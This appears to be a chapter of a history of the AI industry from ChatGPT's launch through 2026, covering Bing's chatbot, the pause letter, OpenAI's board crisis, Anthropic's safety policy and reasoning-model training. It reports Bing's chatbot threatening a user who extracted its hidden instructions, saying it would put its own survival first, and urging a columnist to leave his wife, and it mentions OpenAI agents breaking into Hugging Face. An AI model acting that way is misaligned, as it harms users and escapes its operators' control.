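OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and expected it to be the model that impressed people. ChatGPT used an older model, GPT-3.5, with further training on conversations. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI's leaders shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of more specialised products, then revived it in November when those failed to catch on inside the company. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman said. Employees instead told The Atlantic's reporters that the leaders released it because they had learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and wanted to be first.

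According to The Verge (2024), John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, made the final decision two weeks before the release. Both explanations remain possible, since Schulman may have chosen the date after others had revived the project. About 10% of the early testers used the chatbot every day, and two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

Hardly anyone at OpenAI predicted how popular ChatGPT would be. Employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic passage quoted by Willison (2023). It had a million users within five days. Some of the company's safety staff didn't know about the launch, and neither did the board. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Helen Toner, then a director, told an interviewer (Fortune, 2024). If the managers really saw ChatGPT as a minor demonstration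 of an old model, their silence is understandable, but it meant the board had no chance to disagree.

Analysts at the bank UBS used web traffic, not OpenAI's records, to estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and no rival estimate suggested slow growth. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) notes that TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. In January, Microsoft agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI. In February, after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman that "sooner is best", OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription.

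### Google and Bing

Google could have released a chatbot first. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, and his colleague Daniel De Freitas had built one at the company by 2020. Google announced a successor to that chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but would not open it to the public, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left that year to found a chatbot company, Character.AI.

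When employees asked about ChatGPT at a meeting in December 2022, Jeff Dean answered that Google had far more reputation to lose than a startup if its chatbot made things up. Google also had more money to lose, because a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for search advertising. Both reasons favoured waiting, so nobody can tell how much of Google's restraint came from concern for the public. That restraint ended within weeks of ChatGPT's success, when managers declared a "code red" and moved staff to AI products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April, Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis.

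Nadella had his own reasons to hurry. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he complained in a 2022 email that Microsoft "will lose 4 bil next year!!!" on its partnership with OpenAI. The day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot based on an early version of GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Nadella said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

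Microsoft's chatbot soon began to threaten people. It told a German student who had published its hidden instructions that it would put its own survival before his. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, during a two-hour conversation that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited users to five questions in a row, because the strangest behaviour came in long conversations. Habryka took the episode as proof of RLHF's commercial value, but his argument relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had not used the method.

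No serious harm followed, and Bing gained hardly any ground on Google. But the launch showed that a large company under competitive pressure would release a system whose behaviour it did not understand. Microsoft later admitted that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed the test.

### The call for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. They argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody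 could understand or reliably control, and should use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check.

No laboratory is known to have paused because of the letter. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. A company that stopped alone would have fallen behind. The signers wanted to solve this problem by having every company stop together, but they had no way to enforce it. Even a successful pause might have achieved little if companies had spent the six months buying chips for a larger training run. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres.

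The letter had more effect on politicians. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law said they shared some of the concerns raised in the letter and called for an international summit. The final law included duties for developers of the most powerful general models, though ChatGPT's popularity alone might well have led to them.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company. In 2015 he had called the prospect of discovery "too sweet" for him to stop his research. Now he said part of him regretted his life's work, and he consoled himself with the usual excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." The history of neural networks mostly supports this for 2012, when a group in Lugano was close behind. It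 is less clear that somebody else would have done his earlier work, when very few people were studying neural networks.

Hinton used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind partly because language models had improved so much and partly because of how digital networks share knowledge. A thousand copies of a model can train on different texts and then average the changes to their parameters, so each copy learns from all the texts. People have to pass on what they know slowly, in sentences. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better way of learning than the brain's.

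This is a good reason to expect machines to know more than any person, but it doesn't show that they would seek control. Hinton's case for that relied on Bostrom's argument that a machine can pursue almost any goal better if it has more power. Hinton's departure changed no company's plans, but it made the fear much harder to dismiss as an outsider's idea, which is partly how the AAAI panel had treated it in 2009.

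### The extinction statement and its critics

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who by then led Anthropic. The statement did not ask anyone to stop what they were doing, which helps explain why the heads of three competing laboratories could all support it. In November 2026 the same organisation gathered signatures for a statement against Anthropic.

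Several researchers thought such warnings drew attention away from harm that was already happening. The pause letter had cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper as evidence. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their two co-authors replied that the letter's signers had ignored the people AI was already hurting, and that talk of powerful digital minds made the products sound more impressive than they were. They wanted laws forcing companies to reveal how they built their systems and to answer for the results. They could cite ChatGPT as an example, since Time had reported in January that a contractor in Kenya paid workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. When asked about Gebru's firing, Hinton said her concerns were less "existentially serious" than his.

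Critics also suspected the companies of wanting rules that small competitors could not afford. Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing system two weeks before the extinction statement, while OpenAI was lobbying to weaken parts of the EU law. These efforts show that the company wanted to influence the rules, but not that its leaders were lying about the danger. Altman had already called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence before OpenAI had any products.

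In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms, using more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiment is only a partial answer to Bender and Gebru, because politicians and officials have limited time and money, and spending them on one risk can leave less for others.

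### The Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May and announced a summit on AI safety in June. It took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and academics complained that Sunak had left the people most affected by AI out of the summit.

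Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and several companies agreed to let governments examine new models before release. Bengio led an international scientific report on the risks. These efforts gave governments some expertise of their own for the first time, but the testing was voluntary and no country accepted a limit on what its companies could build. Political interest also faded. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, and the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, spoke against excessive caution.

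### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board already had the legal power to restrain the company. The board's six members were Altman, Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Much of what happened became public in 2026 through testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

For at least a year, Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman, and he had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to Reuters. Murati had given Altman a written list of complaints in September 2022. Field quotes her in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* as writing that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos. Murati also testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had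 cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, Futurism reports. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

At the board's request, Sutskever put together a 52-page memo, partly from screenshots Murati supplied. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Toner testified that no single incident decided the matter. Ortutay and O'Brien (*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026) quote her describing a "pattern of behavior" related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

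- **Thursday 16 November:** Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive.
- **Friday 17 November:** Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel at about noon, as Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* recounts, and learned that he was out. The board told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid". Brockman lost his board seat and resigned from the company.
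- **Sunday 19 November:** After a weekend of talks about bringing Altman back, the board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. That night Murati texted Altman that things looked "directionally very bad" for him and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".
- **Monday 20 November:** Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, in a letter that more than 750 of them eventually signed. Murati's name came first. Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.
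- **Tuesday 21 November:** The two sides reached a deal late in the evening. Altman returned as chief executive, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Toner blamed Murati for much of the collapse. Murati's concerns had helped persuade the directors to dismiss Altman, but she would not tell her staff so. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that her complaints had only been about management. The two accounts are compatible, since Murati may have wanted a better boss without wanting Altman dismissed, but the directors should have found out what she wanted before they acted. Sutskever criticised the directors for rushing, for inexperience and for taking poor legal advice. He said he had signed the employees' letter to save the company.

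Employees also had a financial reason to oppose the board. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the company would have been worth much less without Altman. The directors gave almost no details about their decision, so staff had little to weigh against that loss. Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers, could offer everyone a job. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not stop the people who built the models from leaving.

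A law firm that reviewed the dispute for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not, as people have often said, concern about product safety. But a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it cannot supervise safety either, and the story about GPT-4 Turbo, if true, is an example. Altman denied being dishonest, and the jury never had to decide whether he had been. Asked whether business partners had called him a liar, he said, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The witnesses against him had left OpenAI or lost their board seats, and Sutskever and Murati now run competing companies. But Sutskever wrote his memo before any of that happened, and he owns about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, which gives him a reason not to damage the company.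 Dario Amodei had compiled similar notes before leaving, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

Microsoft gained influence from the episode. Nadella acknowledged in court that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors in case Altman returned, and had rejected at least two. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company then closed the team he had helped lead, which worked on how to control future, more capable systems.

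### A call for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The pause letter had set a threshold of GPT-4 and a period of six months. The proposed ban had no end date and applied only to systems that nobody had yet built, so people who liked current AI products could sign the statement. The ban would also be harder to enforce, because nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence.

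Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by political opponents including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama. More than 100,000 others later signed. In a poll that the institute commissioned, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was proven safe, or ever. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the sentence about extinction two years earlier, did not sign, and no government adopted the ban.

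## Anthropic, a company founded over safety concerns

In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees who had left because they didn't trust the company's leaders founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice-president of research until he resigned in December 2020, and his sister Daniela.

Anthropic's founders knew more than almost anyone about making language models more capable. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had measured the scaling laws, Tom Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper, and Dario Amodei had helped develop RLHF. If they were right about the danger, their expertise could help them study it, but it could also bring the danger about sooner.

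### Why they left OpenAI

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several former employees thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some also said that Amodei and Altman had clashed personally.

The personal ties were long-standing. To Vima describes a shared house where the Amodeis lived and which Greg Brockman often visited. Brockman had tried to recruit Dario for OpenAI's founding team in 2015. Daniela's fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who also lived in the house, ran a charitable foundation linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members came to regard AI as a neglected danger. *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* (Harvey, 2026) calls the split a personal falling-out that became ideological.

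Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that people were wrong to blame his departure from OpenAI on the Microsoft deal or a dislike of selling products. He had helped turn GPT-3 into a product, and said the disagreement was about how to do such things. He had decided that pursuing his own vision was more productive than arguing with someone else's. These accounts are compatible, since doubts about a chief executive's honesty are both personal and relevant to safety.

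### The founding argument

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the belief that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that it might not go well. In November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, looked back on why he had thought a new company would help. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. The case for Anthropic has three premises:

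1. Many groups can build powerful AI, so somebody will build it even if careful people refuse.
2. Research on making AI safe needs the strongest models.
3. A careful company at the front of the field can get its competitors to behave better.

If all three hold, such a company could make AI safer than it would have been without the company.

When OpenAI's founders set out to compete with Google, they relied on the claim that AI was coming anyway. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a reply to a proposal by Amodei for slowing down, Dave Karpf objects that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. As with OpenAI, a new well-funded competitor could also make the others hurry. Amodei still thinks a halt is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build AI first, but its feasibility depends partly on whether the leading companies ask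 for one.

The claim that safety research needs strong models has better support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could hardly act on their own, deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so nobody could study how to stop them from doing so. But researchers can have access to strong models without building them, and Anthropic itself now gives outside evaluators access like an employee's. Useful methods can also start on simple problems, as RLHF did with simulated robots and Atari games. And if the important research has to wait for dangerous models, researchers will have to do it when competition is fiercest.

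Amodei calls the third premise the "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy published safety methods, and good practices attract staff that competitors also want. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few such messages.

Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs software for learning, found the 2023 statement unpersuasive because it did not address incentives. He points out in *Anthropic* that the founders, investors and employees would all gain from going faster, and that the company had not explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei's story about recruits partly answers the second complaint. Amodei also concedes that the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds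 up the whole field.

### Early money and an unreleased chatbot

Anthropic's first investors included people who had worried about AI for years. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had backed DeepMind, led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. The round raised nearly as much as OpenAI had received from all its donors.

In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, including $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, ran FTX. It went bankrupt that November, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, so neither Bankman-Fried nor the people who took over FTX's assets could direct Anthropic. They sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay FTX's customers.

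People connected with effective altruism or AI safety supplied most of this first $704 million. Google and Amazon invested much larger sums in 2023. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. The first two rounds were about half a per cent of that total.

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it did not want to speed up progress in AI. The decision put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and won the public's attention. Claude came out in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4.

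Keeping Claude private may have delayed the chatbot race by a few months. But if OpenAI's employees were right that their leaders rushed ChatGPT out because they had heard about Anthropic's chatbot, merely building Claude helped start the race Anthropic wanted to avoid.

The company's caution about releases did not last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic described Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, as advancing the frontier, and the post complains that the company never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. The complaint is hard to judge because it rests on impressions given in conversation rather than a published promise.

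### The 2023 safety policy

Anthropic made a more definite promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and worked as follows:

1. **Thresholds.** Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model would reach Level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it could act on its own to a limited extent.
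2. **Safeguards.** Each level came with required protections. At Level 3, they included much better security against theft of the model's parameters and tested defences against misuse.
3. **Tests.** Anthropic would test a model repeatedly during training, at least each time the effective compute behind it had grown fourfold.
4. **Pausing.** If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in words quoted by PC Gamer.

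GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the policy also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy let the company continue while its models were fairly harmless and specified in advance the conditions for stopping.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the Level 3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon, so it added filters to block such answers and tightened its security. The policy had therefore changed how Anthropic released a product. But Anthropic also wrote the policy, judged whether it had followed it and could change it. Eight days before the release, it narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered some of the company's own employees.

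### Dropping the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions. The new version replaces the commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's safety goals, and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. Time reported that the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

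Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who did not want the company to bind itself in advance. A pause by Anthropic alone might not make the world safer if less careful companies would then take the lead.

But all this was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to stop when safeguards lag only matters when stopping is hard, and it is hard mainly because competitors carry on. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded nobody should rely on any laboratory's commitments. The company's reasons also count against its founding argument, because its purpose was to influence what others did, and after five years it said it could not pause because others would not.

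Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the pace at which capabilities improve. In a filing of 10 November, when it was about to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

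*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with a safety report, dated one day earlier, on Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In that report, the company wrote that it did not think the model had reached the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both judgements can be true, because the report's is about a single model and the filing's is about where the research is heading. Declaring the threshold met before a model has clearly crossed it is the cautious choice. Under the 2023 rules, though, the company would have had to pause if safeguards were missing at that point.

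The conflict shows in Mowshowitz's reading of the original prospectus, where Anthropic told investors that having AI help build better AI was central to its business and that it would lose to its competitors without it. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is essentially the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that executives expressed more fear in private than in public. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he accused both companies of not acting responsibly.

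Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both men.

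Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. The two statements are better evidence of what people inside the company believe than of the risk itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received any shares, and Hubinger described his own employer's lack of a plan shortly before the company went public. Both facts are evidence against critics' long-held suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing.

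By 10 September, Coxon's post had over 150 million views. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had left readers frightened without telling them what to do. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon's announcement and was moving to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an equally serious incident partly by luck.

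Amodei responded within days by calling for slower progress. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved than OpenAI's, might take over much of the internet. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access, and asked for limits on the pace of development that would bind the whole industry and eventually other countries. Altman and Elon Musk reacted favourably. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), credits the chief executives' calls and Coxon's post for a surge in public attention. Karpf asked why the company winning the race should be allowed to decide its speed.

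### Bengio's appeal and the November statement

Yoshua Bengio went further on 8 October and asked employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies (Bengio, 2026). He addresses "the researchers I trained" and admits that he ignored earlier warnings because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. He rejects the argument that the United States must beat China to self-improving AI, and the similar argument that each American company makes about the others. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely.

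Bengio grants that staff at these companies see far more than the public does. If the most cautious people leave, the ones who remain may take bigger risks. But Amodei himself believes that competitors change their practices when they lose recruits, which implies that departures can also put pressure on a company. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It had just received more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. Anthropic raised about 400 times as much in its share sale six weeks later.

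On 18 November, the day before that sale, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' three charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while selling it to investors as an advantage.
- It weakened its safety policy by dropping the promise to pause.
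- It lobbied to weaken laws on AI safety.

Anthropic's own documents support the first two, but the third is more disputed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill that the company drafted. The bill was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and it would have overridden so many state laws that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill.

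*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible. The wording helped to unite people with such different views because it accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which can mean too little regulation to one signer and too much to another. The signers therefore agree that Anthropic is untrustworthy but not on what it should do.

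A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety first. The share sale, the largest ever, raised more than $81 billion while over 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside the company's headquarters.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose on the news. So a company can delay on its own without frightening its investors, at least when it is in the lead and the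 delay is short. But nothing obliged Anthropic to delay, and it can decide differently next time.

### How to tell whether the argument was right

Anthropic succeeds by its own standard if the world is safer than it would have been without the company, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A disaster caused by one of its models would be strong evidence of failure, but years without a disaster would prove little, because the models may not have been dangerous enough yet to cause one.

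Competitors' behaviour is easier to check. OpenAI published a similar safety policy three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after Anthropic's. GovAI says such policies served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is the best evidence for the Race to the Top, although the British government was also pressing companies for safety policies before the Bletchley summit. But publishing a policy requires little sacrifice. The evidence would be stronger if a competitor accepted a damaging delay because Anthropic had done so first.

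Anthropic's good influence on its competitors would still have to outweigh any acceleration it causes. To use invented numbers, if its example lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but the extra competition left less time for safety research and added three percentage points, the total would be 11%. The company would then have done harm even though its competitors copied it. Evidence that OpenAI or Google released a model earlier in response to Claude would therefore count against the argument, and ChatGPT's release may be an example.

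The result also depends on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's approach could work if the main need is careful people running things well, but not if the problem is much more fundamental. Research can help settle this, for instance by showing whether methods that make today's models behave well still work on stronger ones. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could test that promise only if the company said beforehand which results would change its mind.

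## Reasoning models and the race for capital

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised about 600 times as much as all donors together gave OpenAI in its early years. The leading companies want such sums because their models improve with more computing at every stage. Until 2024, these gains came mainly from more computing during pretraining and the training that follows it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, also improved when it did more calculation before answering.

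### What o1 added

Before o1 answers a question, it writes out a long chain of working, in which it tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. This helps because a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. Writing 5,000 tokens of working before it answers a hard problem lets it do more calculation and use each intermediate result in the next step. Researchers had known since 2022 that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to do this well.

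OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. On the AIME, a competition for strong American high school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, and 83% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. Developers could already use the scaling laws of 2020 to predict how much a bigger training budget would improve a model, and now they could also pay for more computation on a single hard question.

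OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users and published little about its training. *o1 a technical primer* concludes from the announcement that o1 learned to search within its own text, trying one line of reasoning and then another, rather than using a separate search program like AlphaGo's. The primer also acknowledges that outsiders did not know exactly how o1 worked.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

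Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, published both a similar model and its method. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts from V3, the company's pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions. Its training repeated four steps:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes a group of attempts.
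2. A program scores each attempt. It compares the final answer with the correct one or, for a programming problem, runs the code on test cases. It also checks that the working and the answer are in the right places.
3. The program compares each score with the rest of the group: advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group.
4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

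Suppose the model makes four attempts, two right and two wrong, all in the correct format. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The right answers each get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the wrong ones get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training discourages everything in the two wrong attempts, including any sensible steps they contained. But over millions of attempts, it encourages steps that usually lead to right answers more than it discourages them.

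If only one of the four is right, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness. Training therefore requires problems that the model gets right only some of the time.

Proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI had used for Dota 2 and InstructGPT, normally needs a second network to predict how well an attempt will go. DeepSeek used the group average instead, which saves computation. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

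R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0% for single attempts, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper. V3's training text runs to July 2024, after that year's competition, and DeepSeek admits that its filters could miss paraphrased test questions. Any they missed might have raised the starting score, but they hardly explain the improvement, because the later training used only problems from before 2023.

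The model's attempts also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had shown the model how to check its work. Attempts that included checking were presumably right more often, so training reinforced checking.

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language and some training on preferences. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, and o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek had to use a reward model for general requests, because no program can check the answers. It found that too much training with the reward model raised R1's reward but made it worse at programming.

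DeepSeek caught up in four months, so OpenAI's decision probably brought reasoning models forward by months rather than years. But DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing from o1 that the approach was worth trying.

### The $6 million model

In January 2025, news reports said that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. The figure came from its earlier paper on V3 and covers only that model's official training run. It leaves out the earlier research and experiments, which most readers assumed it included.

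| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Final training run of V3, at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour | $5.6 million |
| Further training that turned V3 into R1, at the same price | $294,000 |
| Servers available to DeepSeek, estimated by the research firm SemiAnalysis | about $1.6 billion |

The V3 paper said plainly that its figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate is uncertain, and DeepSeek's parent company used some of the hardware too, but the total was certainly far more than $6 million. V3 was still cheap to train compared with GPT-4, which Altman had said cost more than $100 million, although that was nearly two years earlier, when a dollar bought less computing.

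On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in history. Investors feared that if a leading model cost so little, nobody would need so many chips. But they were comparing the cost of one training run with other companies' whole budgets. Reasoning models also need more computing every time somebody asks a question, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. The large American companies then increased their spending, and Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer.

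### Who pays

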